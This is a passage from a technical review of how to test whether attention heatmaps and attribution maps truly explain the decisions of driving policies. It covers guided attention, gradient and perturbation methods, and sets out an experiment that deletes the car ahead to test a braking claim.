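*AEGIS* applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It trained a network to predict human gaze from recordings of where 20 people looked while driving in a virtual-reality simulator. For the first 500 steps of training, the driving policy's attention had to match the predicted gaze. After that, the policy could change its attention freely.

In a town the policies had not trained in, the guided policy succeeded in 62% of car-following runs and 65% of left turns, compared with 18% and 33% for the same network without guidance. Results varied a lot between the five copies of each policy. In four further scenarios, where parked or passing vehicles hide a pedestrian or car, the researchers also tried other kinds of guidance:

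| Guidance | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 66% | 72% | 84% | 79% |
| Maps computed from a network | 63% | 63% | 83% | 77% |
| Random masks | 23% | 43% | 72% | 65% |
| None | 21% | 59% | 75% | 70% |

Random masks didn't help overall, so the benefit depends on where the guidance points. But human gaze was only slightly better than the computed maps, which suggests that useful targets don't have to come from people.

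Because the guidance ends early, the final share of attention on cars is more informative than in CIL++. In left turns, cars made up 33.5% of the heatmap area above a threshold of 0.1 for the guided policy, compared with 22.0% for the gaze network. The policy therefore did more than copy its target, and reward training may have favoured attention to cars. However, in the left-turn and car-following scenarios, the same attention layer feeds an output that predicts the time to a collision with the nearest vehicle. Attention to a car could help with that prediction more than with the choice of action.

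The paper also claims that in left turns the guided policy acts on the correct cue, the oncoming car, while the unguided one acts on the pavement. Its evidence is the heatmaps and the success rates. From the training town to the new one, the unguided policy's success rate fell from 71% to 33%, while the guided policy's fell from 71% to 65%. The larger fall suggests that the unguided policy learned something that didn't transfer, which could be the pavement, the shape of the junction or the usual timing of the traffic. Changing only the pavement, and then only the oncoming car, would separate these explanations.

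The researchers also asked 80 people to rank videos of the policies, and the guided policy ranked as the easiest to understand. This is evidence that its heatmaps are plausible, but some of its failures are a reason not to read more into them. In one failure, attention stays on a bend in the road while the ego car runs into the car ahead.

### Attention trained on the policy's own gradients

Both kinds of guidance described so far depend on an outside judgment of what matters. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, derived the attention target from the policy itself. Their policy learned to park by imitating a conventional planner in CARLA. It combines six camera images into a bird's-eye grid and multiplies the features in each cell by a weight from an attention map. During training, the researchers compute the gradients of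 the steering, throttle and brake outputs with respect to the features and train the attention map to match those gradients.

This is a better target for a faithful heatmap because it concerns the policy's output, not what people consider important. The map also restricts the controller's input to the features multiplied by the map, so a cell with a value of zero passes on nothing of its own, though neighbouring cells may still contain some of its information.

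The policy parked successfully in 87.5% of tests with the gradient-trained map, 81.0% without the map, and 82.4% with an ordinary learned attention module, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures measure how well the policy parks. Chen and colleagues don't compare the finished map with new gradients or with the effect of removing a parked car.

That comparison would be useful for two reasons. The gradients pass through the attention map on their way back to the features, so a cell with a low value will tend to have a low gradient, and this could reinforce the map's early mistakes. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. If a parked car already makes the policy brake as hard as it can, a slight change to that car's features may have no effect, even though removing the car would release the brake. The tests had no moving traffic, so they also don't show how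 the method would work with other cars on the road.

### A mask that steers attention but hardly changes the plan

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) reports some of the checks that the other studies lack. Its policy learned by imitating recorded driving. A vision-language model processes two front-camera images and a fixed instruction, "predict trajectory". A second network then attends to the resulting tokens and plans the next 2.5 seconds.

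A small gating network gives each image token $p$ a mask value $m_p$ between 0 and 1, and these values average 0.2 in every frame. The planner adds $\log m_p$ to the token's attention score $s$ before the softmax. Since $e^{s+\log m_p}=m_p\,e^{s}$, this multiplies the token's weight by $m_p$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A token with a mask value of 0.8 therefore gets 16 times the weight of a token with the same score and a mask value of 0.05.

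As expected from this design, attention largely follows the mask, with a rank correlation of 0.827. The mask covers only image tokens, though, and 26.1% of the attention is on text tokens, which a heatmap drawn over the camera image would leave out. The instruction is the same in every scene, so its words can't help with planning, but inside the vision-language model the text tokens may have picked up information about the images.

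Hiratsuka and colleagues then changed the mask or the images and measured the average error at the end of the planned path over 240 recorded situations:

| Change | Final position error (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.023 |
| Mask switched off | 1.016 |
| Mask values shuffled between positions | 1.031 |
| All image tokens removed | 1.418 |
| Camera images blacked out | 1.564 |

The last two rows show that the policy uses the images, but it seems to matter little which image tokens the mask favours. Shuffling the mask should send attention to quite different parts of the scene, yet it raised the error by less than a centimetre. One likely reason is that the tokens overlap in content, as Mallak and colleagues found for another pretrained model. The planner also receives the car's recent motion and usually a target point about 25 metres ahead, which together determine much of a 2.5-second path.

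When the researchers withheld the target point from the planner but not from the gating network, the mask's pattern did give the planner a little information about where the car should go. The error was 1.094 metres with the learned mask and 1.155 metres with a shuffled one. In simulated driving, the masked policy scored 0.517 and an unmasked one 0.479, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

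These averages could obscure a few scenes in which one car determines the plan, and removing every image token at once can't show how much the plan depends on cars in particular. Still, the shuffling test takes little compute and would be worth running on any policy with guided attention. If moving the attention elsewhere barely changes the plan, the original heatmap can't explain much about the plan.

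### Does guidance make a model rely on what it attends to?

An attention target could teach a network to extract more information from cars, and later layers could then learn to use it. *CAMAL* (2026) measured something close to this in image classifiers. It trained attention with segmentation masks, then removed pixels in order of attention, highest first. The guided model's confidence in its prediction fell substantially faster than a comparison model's, and it also recovered faster when the pixels were restored in the same order.

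So guided attention can be more faithful as well as more readable. This doesn't necessarily mean that guidance made the model rely more on the object, because the test removed different pixels from each model's input. If both models had always relied on the object but the comparison model's attention was scattered over the background, its confidence would fall slowly at first because the test would start by removing background pixels. Removing the same object from both models' inputs would show whether guidance changed what the model relies on or only where its attention falls.

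The driving studies by Porres and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't include either version of the test, and neither does *AEGIS*. They show that guidance can improve driving, but not whether the guided policies rely more on cars.

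## What can be measured instead of attention, and how far can those measures be trusted?

Researchers can measure how a policy's output responds to its input, instead of reading attention weights, by using gradients, blurred images or scenes with an object removed. For a claim about one particular car, deleting that car in a simulator gives the most trustworthy evidence, though gradients take much less compute. All of these measures can mislead, usually because the change to the input is too small or unrealistic, or because researchers track the wrong output.

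### Gradient maps

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which an output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Software can calculate the gradients for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, even if the network has no attention layer. Making a map of these gradients takes little more computation than one ordinary decision.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Carl-Lead*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy for intersections without traffic lights. The policy receives bird's-eye images that combine laser distance measurements with a road map. It estimates the future reward $Q$ of four target speeds (0, 10, 20 and 30 km/h) and picks the speed with the highest estimate. The gradient map shows

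$$\left|\nabla_s \max_a Q(s,a)\right|$$

where $s$ is the input and $a$ is the target speed. Cai and colleagues show three moments of one left turn. While the ego car is slowing down for traffic, the largest gradients are around the other vehicles. Once it accelerates, they are scattered along the road ahead. The researchers conclude that the policy has learned to pay attention sensibly.

However, this map explains the estimated reward, not the choice of speed. A nearby car could be highlighted on the map without affecting the choice if it lowered every estimate equally, as the traffic jam does. The gradient of the difference between the two highest estimates would be more informative. It would also be easy to compute, because the network forms each estimate by adding a shared value for the situation to a separate term for each speed, and the shared value cancels out in the difference.

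Gradients also miss effects that have reached a limit, such as when a parked car already makes a policy brake fully. Suppose a policy's braking is $\min(1, 2v)$, where $v$ measures how visible the car is, from 0 (no car) to 1 (clearly visible). At $v=1$ the gradient is zero, even though the policy would not brake at all without the car.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients address this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $b$, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the real input $x$. For an output $S$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

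$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

where $\partial_i S$ is the gradient for that pixel and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the braking example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 1, which is the full effect of the car. With many pixels, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

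Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, applied this method to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to race against 19 computer-controlled cars. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel front view and has a memory, but no attention layer. The baseline was the same image, blurred by averaging over squares of 7 by 7 pixels. The researchers computed gradients for 20 images between the baseline and the original, which took about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient map, and highlighted the pixels that made up the top 90% of the attribution.

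When opponents are near, the map highlights the lower parts of their cars and the shadows beneath them, which Lee and colleagues suggest the agent uses to judge chances to overtake. On straight sections, the map highlights the vanishing point, treelines and skylines, which they suggest the agent uses to work out where it is on the track.

The choice of baseline makes this pattern hard to interpret. The formula multiplies by $x_i-b_i$, so a pixel that blurring leaves unchanged gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. The middle of a plain car door or a patch of clear sky would get almost nothing, while sharp borders, such as those of shadows, treelines and skylines, could get a lot. The agent may well rely on these features, but the method is biased towards them regardless. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly attributed pixels were crucial to racing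 performance, but they don't repeat that test for this agent.

A better baseline for a claim about an opponent would be the same frame drawn without that car. The attributions would then add up to the effect of removing the car, and the map would show how this effect is divided among, say, its wheels and brake lights. But the images between the baseline and the original frame would contain a half-transparent car, which the agent has never seen.

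Lee and colleagues also trace attributions back through the agent's memory and find that earlier frames contribute to the current action. A map of the current frame alone would not show this. The result fits their finding that a version without the memory couldn't overtake any opponents.

### Blurring one region at a time

Perturbation maps avoid gradients. Researchers alter one region, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. They blurred the image around one point and scored that point by

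$$S=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is the blurred one, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores that the softmax turns into action probabilities. An 80-by-80-pixel image has 6,400 such points. The researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the number of extra runs to 256 per frame.

A large $S$ doesn't always mean that the action changes. Suppose a policy scores "slower" at 1.1 and "faster" at 1.0. Blurring a billboard raises both scores by 1, so $S$ is 1, but the probabilities stay the same. Blurring a cyclist raises only "faster", to 1.2. This makes "faster" the more likely action, but $S$ is only 0.02. The map would show the billboard 50 times as bright as the cyclist. Researchers can avoid this by also recording the change in the action's probability.

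The method can also understate the importance of objects the agent remembers. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's movement is predictable, so the agent rarely needs to check it. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent could remember the ball from earlier ones. The low score therefore shows that the latest view of the ball added little, but the ball could still be essential. The same would apply to a car that a driving policy has been following for several seconds.

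In one experiment, they added pixels encoding an expert's preferred action to the top of the screen, and trained agents that could use this hint. Because the researchers had planted the cue, they knew what a good map should highlight. They report that the maps helped non-experts recognise agents that were succeeding for the wrong reasons. A driving study could usefully copy this by planting a coloured marker that predicts when to brake, confirming that the policy depends on it, and then checking which kinds of map highlight it.

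### Blacking out a car or deleting it

Like the blackened blobs in Kim and Canny's study, a black rectangle over a car produces an image unlike those in the policy's training data. It also hides the road behind the car. If the policy keeps braking, the car may have been irrelevant, or the rectangle may be causing the braking. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring for this reason, noting that even a grey square could increase a classifier's confidence that an image contains an elephant. Blurring works well for a small ball, but a blurred lorry that fills a third of the image is still recognisable as a large vehicle.

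A simulator can redraw the scene without the car or its shadow and show the road behind it, so the new image resembles those from training. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of Atari games for the same reason. With recorded video, image-editing software has to invent the hidden part of the road, so the result depends on how well the software does this.

Deleting a vehicle in a simulator can still produce an odd situation. If the ego car has slowed to 5 km/h behind a lorry and the lorry is deleted, the ego car will be crawling along an empty road, which may have been rare in training. Deleting a vehicle can also reveal a second car that gives the policy a new reason to brake.

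For policies that receive a list of road users, researchers can remove one from the list. In *RDAR*, Bosio, Woelki and colleagues (2025) expect this to cause little distortion because the number of road users varies in ordinary traffic. They are more cautious about removing road information, which could create inputs unlike any in training.

### Learning which road users a policy can ignore

Removing road users one at a time requires running the policy once for each of them, plus once for the complete scene. RDAR replaces these runs with a second network that scores every road user at once. Bosio and colleagues developed RDAR at Zoox, which builds self-driving vehicles. The driving policy, which they call a pre-trained behaviour model, stays frozen. They don't specify whether it learned by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

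Reinforcement learning trains the scoring network. At each step the network scores the road users, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system samples $k$ road users from them. The driving policy receives only those $k$ and acts in a simulator. If the selection omits a car that matters, the policy may hit it, and the scoring network gets a low reward. The value of $k$ varies between training scenarios, so the network has to learn a full ranking. After training, the system always keeps the $k$ highest-scoring road users.

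Training used about two million ten-second scenarios from real city driving, and the test used 12,000. With $k$ at 10, the results were:

| How the ten road users were chosen | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|
| At random | 12.5% |
| Nearest to the ego car | 1.34% |
| RDAR | 0.77% |
| Largest effect when removed individually | 0.75% |
| No selection (the policy receives everyone) | 0.68% |

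Ten road users are therefore nearly enough, although the complete scenes contain about 100. RDAR did about as well as individual removal, since the difference between 0.77% and 0.75% is only two or three scenarios. RDAR and the unfiltered policy differ by about 11 scenarios, which could be partly chance.

RDAR measures whether a policy can drive well without a road user, not whether that road user changes what the policy does, which limits its use for explaining the policy. Suppose a policy slows down slightly for every parked van. Hiding the vans would do no harm and might even improve the reward, so RDAR would give them low scores even though they influence the policy. Individual removal would detect that influence. Bosio and colleagues see this as a weakness of individual removal, because a different action isn't necessarily a worse one. Their objection makes sense when the aim is to save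 computing time, but someone looking for a policy's mistakes needs to know about the vans.

The scores are also relative, like attention weights, so some road user always ranks first, even on a street where none of them matters. But RDAR can detect delayed effects that a single-moment removal test misses, such as a collision that happens because the policy didn't see a cyclist three seconds earlier.

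### Blocking attention to one kind of input

Researchers can also stop a model from attending to certain tokens and see whether its plan changes. They usually do this by setting the tokens' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking three kinds of token: camera images, the ego car's recent motion, and the reasoning that the model writes before it plans. It used two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5, both trained first on recorded examples and then with reinforcement learning. In the test scene, the ego car accelerates straight through a green light.

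With the written reasoning blocked, the planned paths deviated from the recorded path as follows:

| Inputs still available | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and recent motion | Some deviation | No deviation |
| Images only | Some deviation | Some deviation |
| Recent motion only | Large deviation | Large deviation |
| Neither | Large deviation, unstable | Large deviation, unstable |

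The images mattered most, and recent motion mattered less. Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with five false versions, including one that said the light had turned red and one that called for a left turn. None changed the plan as long as the models had the images. Without images, OpenREAD's plans began to follow the false reasoning, while Alpamayo 1.5 was unaffected by it in every condition.

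Ignoring a false statement about a red light is arguably correct when the camera shows a green one, so the results with images are weak evidence that the reasoning is useless. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 without images are stronger evidence. But these results all come from one scene, and the paper describes the outcomes without giving measurements.

Blocking a model's reasoning can make the content of that reasoning seem crucial when it isn't. In the same test, blocking the reasoning of two general-purpose models made their plans collapse, but replacing it had no effect while images were available. The models seem to have needed some text in that position, whatever it said, much like the language models that stopped working without their first few tokens.

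The same technique could test the influence of a single car. Researchers could block attention from the planning tokens to that car's tokens, delete the car in a separate run, and compare the resulting plans. If deletion changes the plan but blocking doesn't, information about the car is probably reaching the plan through other tokens.

Testing how a model responds to a change requires changing the scene itself, not just describing the change in words. Chembu and colleagues also described to 13 models in words a change to a scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. One model, Orion, gave nearly the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. Across the 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes in traffic had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths ($r=-0.1$).

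### Randomising the network's weights

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the image, which any edge detector could do without access to the policy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that replaces an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the new maps with the original. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the network has learned.

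Plain gradient maps changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This adds to the doubt about the skylines and treelines in the racing agent's maps. Lee and colleagues could randomise their agent and see whether the same borders still stand out.

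*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned what a failure means, finding that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation also passed on these tasks, as its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network. A similar test for driving could use scenes with a car and a traffic light and compare a policy rewarded only for responding to the car with one rewarded only for responding to the light.

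Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because a map can depend on the learned parameters and still highlight the wrong object. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a vision transformer, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, since the result shows only that the maps depend on the learned parameters.

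Attention heatmaps have a problem with this check because the attention weights in a layer depend only on that layer and the ones before it. If the decoder of Leurent and Mercat's intersection policy were randomised, the policy would choose arbitrary actions, but its heatmap for any given scene would stay the same. Gradient maps would change, because they depend on every layer between the input and the action.

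### Testing the claim "this policy brakes because of the car ahead"

Testing this claim requires a prediction that could turn out false. The plan below is for a policy that outputs an acceleration and drives in a simulator. Its numbers are suggestions, and researchers should set their own before looking at any results.

| Part of the test | Suggested choice |
|---|---|
| Scenes | 200 moments from separate drives in which the policy brakes harder than 1 m/s² behind another car |
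| Prediction | Deleting the car ahead removes at least half of the braking in most scenes |
| Intervention | Delete the car from every frame in the policy's memory, keep the ego car's recorded motion and all other objects, and draw the frames again |
| Control object | Delete a car of similar apparent size that has no plausible influence on the ego car, such as one parked off the road |
| Noise floor | Compare two averages of 20 runs of the same unedited scene, and take the 99th percentile of the differences over all scenes |
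| Random seeds | 20 runs per version of each scene, and five separately trained copies of the policy |
| Refutation | Deleting the car ahead removes half of the braking in fewer than half of the scenes, or deleting the control object does so in more than a tenth |

Suppose the policy brakes at 3.0 m/s² in one scene and the noise floor is 0.2 m/s². It brakes at 0.4 m/s² when the car ahead is deleted, and at 2.9 m/s² when only the parked car is deleted. This scene fits the prediction, because deleting the car ahead removes 2.6 m/s² of braking, which is well over half and far above the noise floor, while deleting the parked car removes only 0.1 m/s², which is below it.

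Deleting the car from the whole memory avoids the problem with the ball in Pong. Chembu and colleagues define causes in traffic similarly, by imagining the object absent for the full two seconds before the decision. They also labelled visible objects that could not plausibly influence the ego car. Two people labelling such objects independently agreed almost perfectly (0.91, where 1 is complete agreement), so suitable control objects should be easy to find. Agreement was lower, at 0.63, for objects that could become relevant within half a second, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and these would make poor controls.

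The 20 runs matter if the policy samples its actions at random or if its output depends on the order in which objects are listed. Averaging the runs keeps the noise floor low, so that researchers don't mistake moderate braking for noise, as they could with the high floors in the PlanT 2.0 study. If the policy always gives the same output for the same scene, one run is enough, and researchers should set a threshold at the smallest change that would matter on the road. They need the five trained copies only for a claim about the training method, since they can test a claim about one finished policy on that policy alone.

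Over 200 scenes, the results could look like one of these invented outcomes:

| Braking at least halved without the car ahead | Braking at least halved without the control car | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 164 scenes | 6 scenes | The claim holds in most scenes |
| 70 scenes | 6 scenes | The claim fails as a general account, because braking usually has another cause |
| 164 scenes | 150 scenes | The claim fails, because the policy reacts to almost any deletion |

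In the first outcome, the success rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 87%. With only 12 scenes, the interval would extend more than 20 percentage points on either side. Each scene needs 80 runs, made up of two sets for the unedited scene and one set for each deletion, so 200 scenes and five policies need 80,000 runs. At the original PlanT's speed of 11 milliseconds per run, that takes about 15 minutes, though drawing camera images would add to it.

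In the second outcome, researchers should look at the 130 scenes where the policy kept braking. Some may contain another reason to brake, such as a red light or a second car in the queue. Deleting both that object and the car ahead would show whether either one was enough to cause the braking. If the policy still brakes, the next things to change are the stop line, the speed limit and the ego car's own motion.

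To test a heatmap against these results, researchers would need to add scenes in which the policy follows a car without braking. They could then check whether the attention weight on the car ahead predicts how much the acceleration changes when that car disappears, and whether it does so better than the distance to the car.
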